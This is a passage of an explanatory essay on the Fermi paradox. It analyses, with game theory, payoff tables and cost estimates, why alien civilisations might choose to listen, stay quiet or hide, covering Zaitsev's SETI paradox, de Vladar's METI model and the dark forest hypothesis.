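# Why civilisations might all choose not to broadcast: silence as a game-theoretic equilibrium

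## The silent sky and the game theory needed to discuss it

Astronomers have looked for signs of technology beyond Earth since the 1960s and have found none. One proposed explanation is that other civilisations exist, perhaps in large numbers, and each does best by staying quiet as long as the others do. Game theorists would call this shared silence an equilibrium.

### What nobody has found

The puzzle dates from a lunch at Los Alamos in 1950, when the physicist Enrico Fermi asked his colleagues where everybody was. Michael Hart turned the question into a formal argument in 1975, according to *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (2019), and it has been called the "Fermi paradox" ever since. A craft moving at a tenth of the speed of light crosses the galaxy in about a million years, and Earth is 4.5 billion years old. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Search for Technosignatures*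 that a single long-lived civilisation could have made that crossing 4,500 times since Earth formed. Hart, and later Frank Tipler, concluded from the absence of visitors that humanity is alone. Vidal and colleagues think this conclusion is premature because nobody has searched systematically for traces of past visits.

*The Great Silence* (Brin, 1983) gave its name to a puzzle wider than the absence of visitors: there is no apparent evidence of other civilisations, whether signals, artefacts or visits. This wider puzzle also survives an objection to the older one. Robert Gray argued in 2015 that the Fermi paradox was neither Fermi's nor a paradox, because Fermi had only doubted that interstellar travel was feasible. In *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, Ćirković (2016) replies that what Fermi meant is a historical question, and that visits are a special case of the traces one would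 expect to see. Ćirković adds that the puzzle has become harder to explain, because the median age of Earth-like planets in the galaxy is about 6.4 billion years, so a typical civilisation elsewhere could have had almost two billion years more than humanity to become noticeable.

Brin, who has spent decades cataloguing explanations for the silent sky, counts more than a hundred in Cato Unbound's *SETI, METI and the paradox of extraterrestrial life*. Most of them reduce some factor in the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy by multiplying the rate at which suitable stars form, the fractions that go on to have planets, life, intelligence and technology, and the time a civilisation lasts. An equilibrium of silence allows any number of civilisations and reduces only how visible they are.

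The sky may instead be silent because nobody is there. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that once we take the scientific uncertainty in those factors seriously, it is not at all unlikely that humanity is alone in the galaxy. So a reader could accept all the game theory below and still doubt that it describes anything real.

### Not broadcasting, hiding and striking

"Staying quiet" can mean several things, and much of the confusion in this subject comes from running them together.

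A civilisation that does not broadcast sends no signal meant for others to find, but it may still be easy to detect. Its radars, city lights and waste heat are technosignatures, a term Jill Tarter coined in 2007 for observable traces of technology, intended or not. Humanity is roughly in this position. It listens and looks for others, which is called SETI (the search for extraterrestrial intelligence), and makes no effort to hide its own technosignatures. It has done very little METI, the deliberate sending of messages to possible civilisations, which older papers call active SETI. The best-known example is the 1974 message from the Arecibo radio telescope.

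Hiding is different from not broadcasting. A civilisation that hides suppresses the traces by which others could find it, which means spending resources or giving up large, conspicuous projects. Both differ from a first strike, which is an attack on a civilisation that one has located and that has not yet attacked. A first strike requires a target and a weapon that works across interstellar distances.

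These behaviours would look different to astronomers. If civilisations merely refrain from broadcasting, astronomers should find no messages but might well find waste heat or large structures. If civilisations hide successfully, astronomers should find nothing. If they strike, the victims fall silent, but the strikes themselves may be visible.

An argument for not broadcasting does not carry over to hiding, nor does an argument for hiding carry over to attacking. If transmitters are too expensive to be worth running, a civilisation has a reason not to broadcast, and if anything a reason not to hide either, because hiding is a further expense. If being found is dangerous, it has a reason to hide, provided hiding works. It does not follow that it should attack anybody, since an attack might well give away its position.

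The dark forest hypothesis, named after Liu Cixin's 2008 novel, holds that civilisations are common, hide out of fear, and destroy those they find. Several writers separate the hiding from the striking. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) uses "Dark Forest" only for the strategy of hiding and treats the systematic destruction of potential rivals by probes as a separate proposal, the Berserker hypothesis. Smith, in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd*, asks who would do the exterminating if everyone were concealing their strength. A formal reconstruction of the novel's reasoning by changkun, in *Dark Forest Theory*, finds that the case for silence needs only weak assumptions, while striking first is just one of two equilibria. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, considers only whether a civilisation that has already located another should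 strike, collaborate or do neither, and so does not address whether to broadcast.

### Best replies and Nash equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the choices open to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of choices. A payoff is a number that measures how much the player wants an outcome, and the player may want it for reasons other than money or self-interest.

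A player's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others choose. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best reply to the others' choices, so nobody gains by changing alone. For example, suppose two civilisations want to make contact, but each can use only one of two radio frequencies. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they make contact and 0 if they miss. In every table here, the first number in a cell is the payoff to the player named at the left.

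| | B uses frequency 1 | B uses frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses frequency 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| A uses frequency 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both civilisations use frequency 1, they are in a Nash equilibrium, because either would lose contact by switching alone. The same is true if both use frequency 2. Games like this, in which players do well by matching each other, are called coordination games. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome that would last if the players reached it, but the definition doesn't let us predict which of the two equilibria they will reach, or whether they will reach either.

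### Dominant strategies and the prisoner's dilemma

Sometimes a player can ignore what the others are doing. A dominant strategy is a choice that is best whatever they do. Let contact now be worth 3 to each of two civilisations, and let it happen whenever at least one of them sends. Sending costs A 4 and costs B only 1. (The figures are purely illustrative.)

| | B listens | B sends |
|---|---|---|
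| A listens | 0, 0 | 3, 2 |
| A sends | −1, 3 | −1, 2 |

Listening is A's dominant strategy because A does better by listening whatever B does. B has no dominant strategy because it would rather send if A listens, and listen if A sends. But if B knows A's payoffs, it can work out that A will listen, so B sends. The only Nash equilibrium has A listening and B sending. The outcome in which both stay quiet is not stable, even though A will never transmit.

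When both players have a dominant strategy, they can reach an outcome neither likes. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, usually told as a story about two prisoners who each decide whether to confess. "Silence" is the cooperative move in that story, which is confusing in a discussion of silent civilisations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives another story with the same structure. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one; Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one. Each can keep the cap or give it to the other. Suppose each values the cap they start with at 1, the other's cap at 2, and both together at 3.

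| | Rose gives | Rose keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Bill gives | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Bill keeps | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Rose gives, Bill gets 3 by keeping and 2 by giving. If Rose keeps, Bill gets 1 by keeping and 0 by giving. Keeping is therefore dominant for Bill, and by symmetry for Rose, so both keep and get 1 each, although they would get 2 each if they swapped. Trust would not help, because Bill would do better to keep the cap even if he were certain that Rose would give.

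According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, dominance reasoning requires each player to know only its own payoffs. If silence were a dominant strategy, civilisations that had never met could each choose it without any theory of what aliens want. That is a demanding condition, because silence would have to be the better choice even if every other civilisation in the galaxy were already broadcasting.

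### The stag hunt and risk dominance

Often a player's best choice depends on what the others do. The stag hunt is an example. It takes its name from a passage in Rousseau about hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a deer, but who may be tempted away by a passing hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) assigns payoffs to a two-player version. A hunter who goes after hare gets 3 whatever the other does. A hunter who goes after stag gets 4 if the other does too, and nothing otherwise.

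| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| One hunts stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| One hunts hare | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Each hunter's best reply is to match the other's choice, so this is a coordination game with two equilibria, one where both hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Both prefer the stag equilibrium. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, neither is tempted to cheat a partner who is sure to turn up, but doubt about whether the other will turn up can keep them from hunting stag.

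Risk dominance concerns how much doubt it takes to make hunting hare the better choice. Suppose a hunter has no idea what the other will do and assumes the chances are even. Hunting stag then yields 4 half the time and 0 half the time, an average of 2, while hunting hare yields 3. Hare is the better choice at even odds, so the hare equilibrium is risk-dominant, even though the stag equilibrium is better for everyone. If *p* is the chance that the other hunts stag, then stag yields 4*p* on average and beats hare only when *p* is above 3/4. The result depends on the payoffs. If a shared stag were worth 7 instead of 4, hunting stag at even odds would yield 3.5 on average, and the stag equilibrium would be risk-dominant.

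Cooperation is harder in larger groups, as David Hume observed about neighbours trying to drain a meadow. Suppose the payoffs are still Skyrms's, but the hunt fails if anyone deserts, and each of the other hunters independently has a 95% chance of turning up. With five others, the chance that they all turn up is about 77%, just enough to justify hunting stag. With six, it falls to about 74%, and hunting hare is the better choice.

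Moving from the hare equilibrium to the stag equilibrium is also hard. In a population where nearly everyone hunts hare, the few who try for stag do badly, and imitation or selection pulls them back. Skyrms reports that with rare random changes of strategy, the population spends almost all its time hunting hare. The most hopeful result comes from a model in which hunters can learn whom to hunt with. If they change partners quickly and strategies slowly, the stag hunters find one another and prosper, and the rest begin to copy them. It is hard to see how civilisations many light-years apart could sort themselves this way.

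Repetition offers another way out of mutual distrust, but it only turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Skyrms uses a dilemma with payoffs of 3 each for joint cooperation, 2 each for joint defection, 4 for a lone defector and 1 for the victim, and a 60% chance of another round after each one. If both players cooperate until the other defects, and then always defect, each can expect a total of 7.5. Someone who always defects gets 7 against such a partner, so defecting is no longer dominant. But defecting is still better against a constant defector, with a total of 5 instead of 4, so there are again two equilibria. Rounds between stars are slow, since a civilisation that sends a question 100 light-years must wait at least 200 years for an answer. As changkun notes, the effect of the delay depends on the civilisation's impatience, so a very patient civilisation could still find cooperation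 worthwhile.

### Unknown aims and mixed strategies

In a game of incomplete information, the players do not know one another's aims or payoffs. The usual approach assumes that each player assigns a probability to every type of opponent it might face and chooses the action with the highest average payoff. A fairly small share of players with different aims can eliminate an equilibrium. Suppose 30% of hunters care only for hare. Even if every other hunter goes after stag, the chance of meeting a stag hunter is 70%, so stag yields 2.8 on average, while hare still yields 3. Hunting stag is then no longer an equilibrium, although most hunters would have been willing to hunt stag together. Dam extends this to civilisations that also do not know how many others are in the game.

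A mixed strategy is a choice made at random with fixed odds. If the two civilisations in the sending game are alike, so that sending lowers each one's payoff by 1, each would prefer the other to send. Sending brings a sure 2, while listening brings 3 if the other sends and 0 otherwise. When each sends with probability 2/3, both options are worth 2 on average and neither civilisation can gain by changing its odds. This is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as are the two outcomes in which one sends and the other listens. One can also read the odds as shares of a population, with two-thirds of civilisations sending and a third listening, which makes the galaxy quieter but not silent. Civilisations don't have to choose at random for this to happen, because small private differences in how much sending lowers their payoffs can sort them into senders and listeners.

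### What an equilibrium explanation has to show

Silence is an equilibrium only if it is a best reply to silence, meaning that a civilisation expects to gain nothing by transmitting while all the others are quiet. *Mutual detectability* (2020) disputes that this condition holds. It starts from the "SETI paradox", the worry that every search must fail if every civilisation capable of SETI decides against METI. The paper argues that the incentive to transmit differs between civilisations, and that universal silence is therefore unstable if civilisations capable of SETI are common.

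It also matters which alternatives an argument compares. The model by changkun compares revealing oneself with hiding, which uses resources. It omits the middle option of not broadcasting, which uses fewer, so a result in favour of hiding doesn't show whether hiding is worth the extra resources.

The argument must also explain why civilisations would end up in this equilibrium and not another. If contact resembles a stag hunt, a galaxy where civilisations talk to each other may be just as stable as a silent one, and better for everybody in it. Silence has an advantage because every civilisation was quiet before it built its first transmitter. Civilisations might also reason their way to caution using risk dominance, or selection might remove the noisy ones. Selection would require somebody to remove them, which brings back Smith's question about who that would be.

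The hardest requirement is that the explanation hold for nearly every civilisation. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* notes that self-destruction would do little to resolve the puzzle if only 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves. Similarly, if 99% of 10,000 civilisations concealed themselves, 100 would still be exceptions. If civilisations decide independently, each must stay silent with a probability of about 99.93% to give even odds that none of 1,000 breaks the silence. A reason that applied to all of them alike would work better than independent decisions, so the explanation depends heavily on whether their incentives really are alike. The silence must also last, possibly for billions of years, and Vidal and colleagues point out that technosignatures can outlive the civilisation that made them. The requirement is somewhat weaker if present searches would miss most broadcasts.

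One argument for silence is that transmitting uses resources, so every civilisation listens and none transmits. Another is that civilisations stay silent because they fear who might be listening. The argument against both is that some civilisation has good reason to transmit whatever the others do.

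## Silence from cost: everyone listens and nobody pays to send

A galaxy could be silent even if nobody in it were afraid, because every civilisation might prefer hearing from others to paying for a transmitter.

### The SETI paradox

Zaitsev, a Russian radio engineer who had sent messages to nearby stars, thought humanity was already listening but hardly sending. In *The SETI Paradox* (2006), Zaitsev reported that about a hundred search programmes added up to several years of observing, while all deliberate transmissions together came to 37 hours. The paradox is that "searching is meaningless if no one feels the need to transmit". Zaitsev added a factor to the Drake equation for the fraction of civilisations that send planned messages. If humanity is typical, that fraction is close to zero, and so is the number of civilisations whose messages anyone could find.

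The imbalance between listening and sending has lasted. In *Reworking the SETI Paradox*, Cortellesi (2020) counted a total of 16 messages to 26 targets, not including the plaques and records aboard a few spacecraft.

In *Rationale for METI* (2011), Zaitsev attributes the silence to fear and, separately, to a preference for receiving over sending. The preference does not depend on any civilisation being hostile.

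Cortellesi restates the paradox to cover technosignatures as well as messages, so that SETI is hopeless only if every civilisation suppresses all its traces, including polluted air and city lights. The cost of transmitters gives no civilisation a reason to suppress those traces, so at most it explains the lack of messages.

### Listening as free-riding

Zaitsev quotes a reason for the preference from the astronomer V. F. Shvartsman, who observed in 1986 that a message and its reply are typically several thousand years apart. The sender therefore learns nothing from the message. On this view, the sender bears the whole cost of something that benefits only the receiver.

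Suppose each of two civilisations gains 1 from detecting a message and loses 0.2 by sending one. Both always listen, and each decides whether to send.

| | B only listens | B sends |
|---|---|---|
| A only listens | 0, 0 | 1, −0.2 |
| A sends | −0.2, 1 | 0.8, 0.8 |

If B only listens, A gets 0 by listening and −0.2 by sending. If B sends, A gets 1 by listening and 0.8 by sending. Listening is better by 0.2 either way, so it is A's dominant strategy and, by symmetry, B's. Both therefore listen, hear nothing and get 0, although each would get 0.8 if both sent. This is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side is tempted to free-ride, which means benefiting from the other's messages without sending any.

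Adding more civilisations doesn't change the result, because a civilisation's own transmitter never adds anything to what its receivers pick up. Even a cost of 0.0001 would produce the same silence, since the sender gets nothing in return. But if a civilisation valued telling others that they are not alone at more than 0.2, sending would become its dominant strategy and the argument would fail. Zaitsev believed that advanced civilisations do feel a need to tell others this.

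People who advise humanity to listen and not send often follow the reasoning in the table. Billingham and Benford (2011), in *Costs and Difficulties of Large-Scale 'Messaging', and the Need for International Debate*, recommend spending limited funds on listening because the same money buys a larger search, listeners don't have to wait for a reply, and the observations are useful to astronomy anyway. They also think sending may be risky. A SETI Institute article, *What If Everybody Is Listening And Nobody Is Transmitting?*, notes that a signal from Earth could take 70,000 years to reach the far side of the galaxy and a reply could take just as long, whereas listening "could succeed tomorrow". Because transmitting is harder, the article leaves it to older civilisations.

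Listening without sending is reasonable for any one civilisation, but it works only if another civilisation sends. The SETI Institute article accepts that searches will fail if there are no older civilisations. They would also fail if older civilisations had reasoned the same way and only listened. *Mutual detectability*, however, argues that two civilisations rarely have an equal incentive to send, because one usually has better evidence that the other exists.

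### What a transmitter costs

Sending a message costs little if nobody has to read it. In 1999 Zaitsev's team used a 70-metre dish in Crimea to send the Cosmic Call to stars between 32 and 70 light-years away. Billingham and Benford calculate that an identical dish could read the message only within 3 light-years, which is closer than any star other than the Sun. An array on the scale of the Square Kilometre Array, a very large radio telescope then in planning, could read it up to 19 light-years away. Receivers much further away might detect the transmission's energy but could not recover its content.

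A beacon detectable from far away is a much bigger project. *Messaging with Cost Optimized Interstellar Beacons* (Benford, Benford and Benford, 2008) works out the cheapest design. The strength of a signal at a given distance depends on the transmitter's power multiplied by the antenna's area, so a builder can save on one by spending more on the other. If cost rises in proportion to each, the total is lowest when the builder spends equal amounts on both. In one example, a continuous beacon with a beam about 10,000 times as strong as the Arecibo telescope's would need about 0.7 gigawatts of power and an antenna 1.6 kilometres across, and would cost about $4.1 billion.

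Larger beacons reach more stars for the money. The required product of power and area rises with the square of the distance, but the lowest cost rises only with the square root of that product, so cost is proportional to range. Doubling the budget doubles the range and reaches roughly four times as many stars, at least out to about 1,000 light-years.

Listening is still better value than broadcasting. Billingham and Benford estimate that a beacon with a range of 1,000 light-years would cost $6.8 billion if it ran continuously, or $1.2 billion if it sent short pulses. The Square Kilometre Array radio telescope, which they put at about $2 billion, could search the whole galaxy for beacons. A small array that watched the galactic plane for brief signals would cost about $20 million.

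Running a beacon could also cost far more than building it. According to Shostak's *The Case for Transmitting to Space*, many SETI scientists think a transmitter must run for hundreds or thousands of years to have much chance of being heard. Benford and colleagues use the rule of thumb that running a large facility costs about a tenth of what it cost to build. If that is a yearly figure, a $4.1 billion beacon would cost over $400 billion to run for a thousand years.

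A civilisation might avoid most of this expense. Shostak suggests sending only when others have a reason to look, such as when a planet passes in front of its star. Borisenko (2026), in *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, imagines civilisations that already run laser links to their neighbours. They could use the same equipment as a beacon for about a day every decade or so, at little extra cost. In the prisoner's dilemma above, even that small cost would deter them. A low-cost beacon matters more in the next model, where the sender has something to gain.

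### De Vladar's friendly and hostile civilisations

*The game of active search for extra-terrestrial intelligence* (de Vladar, 2012; in print 2013) is the fullest game-theoretic treatment of the decision to send. De Vladar supports METI and asks how often humanity should transmit. The paper starts with the prisoner's dilemma, then adds the possibilities that contact is worth more when it runs both ways and that some civilisations exploit those they find.

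Payoffs are measured relative to the value of merely detecting another civilisation, which is set at 1. Let *c* be the cost of sending, *R* the reward of two-way contact, *E* the loss to a civilisation that another exploits, and *f* the share of civilisations that are friendly ("communicative" in the paper, as opposed to "belligerent"). The table below shows the payoffs to one civilisation, and its last column gives the average when that civilisation doesn't know which kind it faces.

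| | Other is friendly | Other is hostile | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both only listen | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It listens, the other broadcasts | 1 + *c* | 1 + *c* | 1 + *c* |
| It broadcasts, the other listens | −*c* | −*c* − *E* | −*c* − *E*(1 − *f*) |
| Both broadcast | *R* | *R* | *R* |

A listener that hears something gets 1 + *c* here, rather than the 1 in the earlier table, because De Vladar counts the *c* saved by not sending as part of the listener's gain. This doesn't affect the comparison between two actions, provided *c* is also added to the payoff for both broadcasting. *R* is therefore the value of two-way contact before subtracting the cost of sending.

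Between friendly civilisations, de Vladar finds a coordination game with two equilibria, one in which both listen and one in which both broadcast. The paper assumes only that *R* is greater than 1, which doesn't guarantee a coordination game. A civilisation facing a broadcaster prefers to broadcast only if *R* is greater than 1 + *c*, meaning that two-way contact adds more to the value of a bare detection than sending costs. When *R* lies between 1 and 1 + *c*, listening without broadcasting is still the dominant strategy, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.

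Between hostile civilisations, a lone broadcaster loses *E* as well as *c*. If both broadcast, de Vladar imagines something like the Cold War, in which mutual fear prevents attacks and the two sides exchange limited information, for a reward of *R*. The paper describes this game as a prisoner's dilemma whose only equilibrium is silence. That also requires *R* to be below 1 + *c*, but the paper's example values are *c* = 1, *R* = 200 and *E* = 1,000, which give a civilisation facing a broadcaster 200 for broadcasting and 2 for listening. Both broadcasting is therefore an equilibrium too, which makes the game a stag hunt. Because only a lone broadcaster loses *E*, that loss makes going first more dangerous but gives neither side a reason to stop once both are broadcasting.

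In a stag hunt, silence depends on what civilisations expect of one another. De Vladar's explanation of the silent sky, which relies on the prisoner's dilemma, therefore works only if talking is worth hardly more than overhearing.

Other features of the payoffs are questionable. The hostile listener gets the same 1 + *c* as a friendly one, so it gains nothing extra by exploiting the sender, and its motive is unexplained. All civilisations face the same costs and rewards, although de Vladar grants that few others are likely to be as young as humanity.

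### How many broadcasters it takes

The average column can show when silence holds. Let *x* be the share of civilisations that broadcast, and suppose it is the same among friendly and hostile ones. A civilisation that only listens can expect *x*(1 + *c*). One that broadcasts gets *R* from a fraction *x* of its encounters and loses *c* + *E*(1 − *f*) in the rest, so it can expect *xR* − (1 − *x*)(*c* + *E*(1 − *f*)). Setting the two equal and solving for *x* gives the break-even share:

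*x*\* = (*E*(1 − *f*) + *c*) / (*E*(1 − *f*) + *R* − 1)

Below *x*\* listening pays better, and above it broadcasting does. If *R* is less than 1 + *c*, then *x*\* is greater than 1 and broadcasting never pays. De Vladar's example values give these thresholds:

| Share of civilisations that are friendly (*f*) | Share that must broadcast before sending pays (*x*\*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 |
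| 0.9 | 0.34 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.005 |

If nobody broadcasts, *x* is 0, which is below the threshold in every row, so universal silence is an equilibrium whatever the share of friendly civilisations. When 90% are friendly, a third of all civilisations would have to be broadcasting before another would benefit from joining them. A civilisation can't observe *x* directly, but a long search that finds nothing suggests that *x* is low, which gives the civilisation a reason to stay quiet. Its silence then makes other civilisations' searches more likely to find nothing.

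Universal broadcasting is also an equilibrium, because *x* is then 1, which is above the threshold in every row. The break-even share is an equilibrium too, but an unstable one. If slightly more civilisations than that broadcast, sending is worthwhile and others join in, and if slightly fewer do, broadcasters stop.

Risk dominance doesn't always favour silence either. If a civilisation is equally likely to meet a broadcaster or a listener, broadcasting is the better choice once more than about 80% of civilisations are friendly. In such a galaxy, the silent equilibrium would persist because everyone started out quiet.

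The thresholds also separate the effects of cost and danger. With no hostile civilisations, cost is the only deterrent, and silence breaks down once more than one civilisation in 200 is broadcasting for reasons of its own. When half are hostile, the danger term *E*(1 − *f*) is 500 and the cost is 1, so the high threshold is almost entirely due to danger. If two-way contact is as valuable as de Vladar supposes, cost alone supports only a fragile silence.

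Another weakness is that nobody in this model can answer a message. Each civilisation chooses once, without knowing what the other has chosen. A friendly listener that hears a message gets a payoff of 2 and never replies, although two-way contact would be worth 200 to it. If friendly listeners replied, hostile ones exploited the sender, and delay didn't matter, a civilisation that broadcast into a silent galaxy would gain 200 with probability *f* and lose 1,001 with probability 1 − *f*. It would gain on average if more than about 83% of civilisations were friendly, and universal silence would then no longer be an equilibrium. A civilisation that cared little about replies thousands of years away would need a higher share of friendly civilisations. De Vladar raises the possibility that one broadcast could set off others, but leaves it to a future model of repeated exchanges.

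### How often de Vladar would have humanity send

Humanity knows neither *f* nor *x*. De Vladar treats every combination of the two as equally likely and sorts the combinations into those that favour broadcasting and those that favour listening. When *E* is large and *R* is about two-fifths of *E*, half of the combinations favour broadcasting. De Vladar then looks for a frequency of broadcasting that would leave humanity equally well off, on average, in both groups. If *R* is small compared with *E*, this frequency is about 2(*c* + 1)/*E*. With *c* = 1 and *E* = 1,000, it is 0.4%, or four messages for every thousand stars that astronomers search.

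The frequency sensibly falls as the danger grows, but the rest of the result is odd. Under the formula, a civilisation should send more often when sending is more expensive. The formula also breaks down as contact becomes more valuable, and once *R* exceeds about a sixth of *E*, its solution is never to send. De Vladar calls this counter-intuitive and suggests that when the rewards are high, a civilisation can benefit from fewer broadcasts. But raising *R* lowers the break-even share, which makes sending worthwhile in more situations. In the paper's example, *R* is a fifth of *E*, so under the formula humanity should stay silent.

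One problem is that this frequency is not an equilibrium strategy; the model's mixed equilibrium is *x*\*. The frequency balances a civilisation's own results across two sets of circumstances, not its choices against another player's, and by the paper's own account these averages are not the payoff matrix of a game.

Another problem is that de Vladar adds up the payoffs over each group of combinations without dividing by the size of the group, so a large group counts for more than a small one. With true averages, no frequency of sending could balance the two groups. A listener does better in the favourable group, where more civilisations are broadcasting, and a broadcaster there does better still, so humanity would be better off in that group however often it sent. The missing division also produces the cut-off at a sixth of *E*. As *R* rises, the favourable group grows, until its total exceeds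 the other's even if humanity never sends.

A civilisation that shared de Vladar's assumptions about *f* and *x* could just compare the average payoffs of always sending and always listening. It should always send when *R* is greater than *E*/2 + 2*c* + 1, which is 503 in the example, and never send when *R* is lower. This is nearly the reverse of the paper's advice, which allows some sending when *R* is low and none when it is high.

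De Vladar also applies the formula to monetary estimates. The Allen Telescope Array, built for SETI, cost about $50 million, and De Vladar assumes that a systematic METI programme would cost ten to a hundred times as much. Adding the value of a detection, based on the largest research grants, gives a *c* + 1 of €0.1 billion to €1 billion. For the loss from exploitation, De Vladar multiplies the cost of the Iraq war, about a trillion dollars, by ten to be safe. The recommended frequency is then between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000.

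For a search that covers a million stars, that means sending messages to 10 to 100 of them. De Vladar divides this by 50 to 100 because most stars will have no civilisation, and arrives at "a couple". The division gives 0.1 to 2, and it assumes that one star in every 50 to 100 has a civilisation, which is extremely generous.

The cost of sending in this estimate is reasonable, since Benford and colleagues also arrive at a few billion dollars for a powerful beacon, but the assumed loss is much too small. Billingham and Benford put the world's annual output at about $70 trillion, so de Vladar's figure for the loss from exploitation by a hostile civilisation is less than two months of output. If the loss were a century of output, the optimal number of messages under the formula would be less than one for the whole million stars.

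## Silence from fear: why hiding can be the safer choice

De Vladar's results depend heavily on how much a civilisation loses when a hostile one finds it. In the dark forest argument it loses everything, and a loss that large can make hiding worthwhile even if detection is unlikely and attackers are rare.

### Liu's argument

In Liu's novel, an astrophysicist encourages a sociologist, Luo Ji, to work out how civilisations would behave towards each other, starting from two axioms. The first is that survival is a civilisation's primary need. The second is that civilisations keep growing while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same.

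Liu adds two ideas. The first is the chain of suspicion. A civilisation cannot tell whether another is peaceful, and even a peaceful one may strike first because it fears an attack or expects others to fear one. The second is the technological explosion. A civilisation's technology may advance enormously in less time than it takes to exchange messages, so even a weak neighbour could become a threat.

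A civilisation that finds another has therefore found a possible enemy that it cannot reliably question and cannot count on staying stronger than. Liu's characters conclude that the safest course is to destroy it. If others reason the same way, any civilisation that reveals its position can expect an attack, so the survivors are the ones that hide. Luo Ji tests the theory by broadcasting the position of a star 50 light-years away, then hibernates to see whether anybody destroys it.

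Distance makes the worry about growth more plausible. If two civilisations are 100 light-years apart, each sees the other as it was a century ago, and a weapon takes at least another century to arrive. An attacker therefore has to guess how strong its target will be at least 200 years after the moment it last observed. An economy that grows by 2% a year is about 52 times as large after 200 years, even without any explosion in growth. *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* describes a more extreme case, a civilisation aboard ships so fast that 10,000 years pass outside for every year on board. Its members could cross the galaxy within a lifetime, but a dangerous rival could arise in what felt to them like a few years. Ships at that speed are also easy to destroy, so their owners have a strong motive to hide.

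According to National Geographic's *What if aliens exist—but they’re just hiding from us?*, most experts are unconvinced that the dark forest explains the silent sky and think other proposals are more likely.

### Why the axioms are not enough

The two axioms alone do not imply that civilisations should hide or attack. changkun shows this with four situations in which both axioms hold and peace is still possible.

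In the first case, civilisations can verify each other's intentions. If each knows that the other will never strike, attacking gains nothing and being found does no harm. Promises would not be enough, because a hostile civilisation can make them as easily as a peaceful one. One possibility is a signal that a hostile civilisation would lose too much by faking. Suppose that any civilisation gains 5 from being trusted, and that a peaceful one loses 2 by irreversibly giving up its weapons while a hostile one loses 8. Only peaceful civilisations would then disarm, so disarmament would prove goodwill. But others must be able to see it, so a civilisation has to reveal itself before it can prove that it is harmless.

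In the second situation, some authority enforces agreements and punishes attackers. In the third, defence is strong enough that attacks never succeed, so any resources used to attack are wasted.

In the fourth, civilisations deal with each other often enough to sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate. Skyrms's payoffs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma allow a rough estimate of how often that is. If one attack leads to fighting in every later round, restraint is the better choice as long as a civilisation values a payoff one round later at least half as much as the same payoff now. Between neighbours 5 light-years apart, a round lasts at least 10 years, so restraint is better only if they discount the future by no more than about 7% a year. At 100 light-years, the limit is about 0.35% a year. The calculation assumes that the victim survives to retaliate, which is doubtful if the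 attack is meant to exterminate it.

To complete Liu's argument, changkun adds five conditions:

1. No authority can enforce agreements between civilisations.
2. Civilisations cannot verify each other's intentions.
3. Messages travel no faster than light, so exchanges are slow.
4. A civilisation's capabilities may leap ahead in less time than an exchange takes.
5. Striking first can, in some circumstances, improve the attacker's chance of survival.

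Together with the axioms, these imply a dark forest in which civilisations hide and, if strikes usually succeed, attack those they find. A check with the proof assistant Lean confirmed that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but it can't show whether the assumptions are true of our galaxy.

Hiding can be the safer choice under far fewer conditions than the full list. An enforcer or long acquaintance might restrain civilisations that respond to threats, but not those that attack regardless. As long as a few of those exist and their attacks sometimes succeed, being found is dangerous. The formal model does not include Liu's second axiom, about finite matter. changkun suggests only that competition for resources might turn more civilisations into threats.

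### When hiding beats broadcasting

The case for hiding comes down to one inequality. Let *b* be the chance that somebody detects a civilisation if it broadcasts, and *h* the smaller chance if it hides. Let *d* be its chance of extinction if somebody detects it, and *u* its chance of extinction otherwise. Extinction means a loss of *M*, broadcasting brings a benefit *G* from contact, and hiding costs *H*. The expected payoffs are:

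- Broadcasting: −[*bd* + (1 − *b*)*u*]*M* + *G*
- Hiding: −[*hd* + (1 − *h*)*u*]*M* − *H*

The civilisation runs the risk *u* in either case, and detection adds *d* − *u* to it. Broadcasting makes detection more likely by *b* − *h*, so it raises the chance of extinction by (*b* − *h*)(*d* − *u*). Hiding is better exactly when

(*b* − *h*)(*d* − *u*)*M* > *G* + *H*

Suppose the chance of detection is 0.10 for a broadcaster and 0.01 for a civilisation that hides. Suppose also that a tenth of civilisations attack whatever they find and that 70% of attacks succeed, so that detection adds 0.07 to the chance of extinction. Broadcasting then raises the chance of extinction by 0.09 × 0.07 = 0.0063, or 0.63%. Hiding is better if *M* is more than about 159 times *G* + *H*. (The cost of a transmitter, which the inequality leaves out, would reduce *G*.)

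Now add the option of neither broadcasting nor hiding. Give it a 0.05 chance of detection, and let *M* be 1,000, *G* be 1 and *H* be 4. Leaving aside the risk that all three options share, the payoffs are:

| | Expected loss from extinction | Benefit or cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast | −7 | +1 | −6 |
| Do neither | −3.5 | 0 | −3.5 |
| Hide | −0.7 | −4 | −4.7 |

Hiding is better than broadcasting, as the inequality implies, but doing neither is best. The danger is great enough to rule out broadcasting but too small to justify the effort of hiding.

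Refraining from broadcasting is worthwhile if broadcasts would make a civilisation much easier to find, so one that is already conspicuous has less reason to refrain. Hiding is a separate decision, and is worthwhile if it removes much of the remaining chance of detection without requiring too great a sacrifice.

### A few attackers are enough

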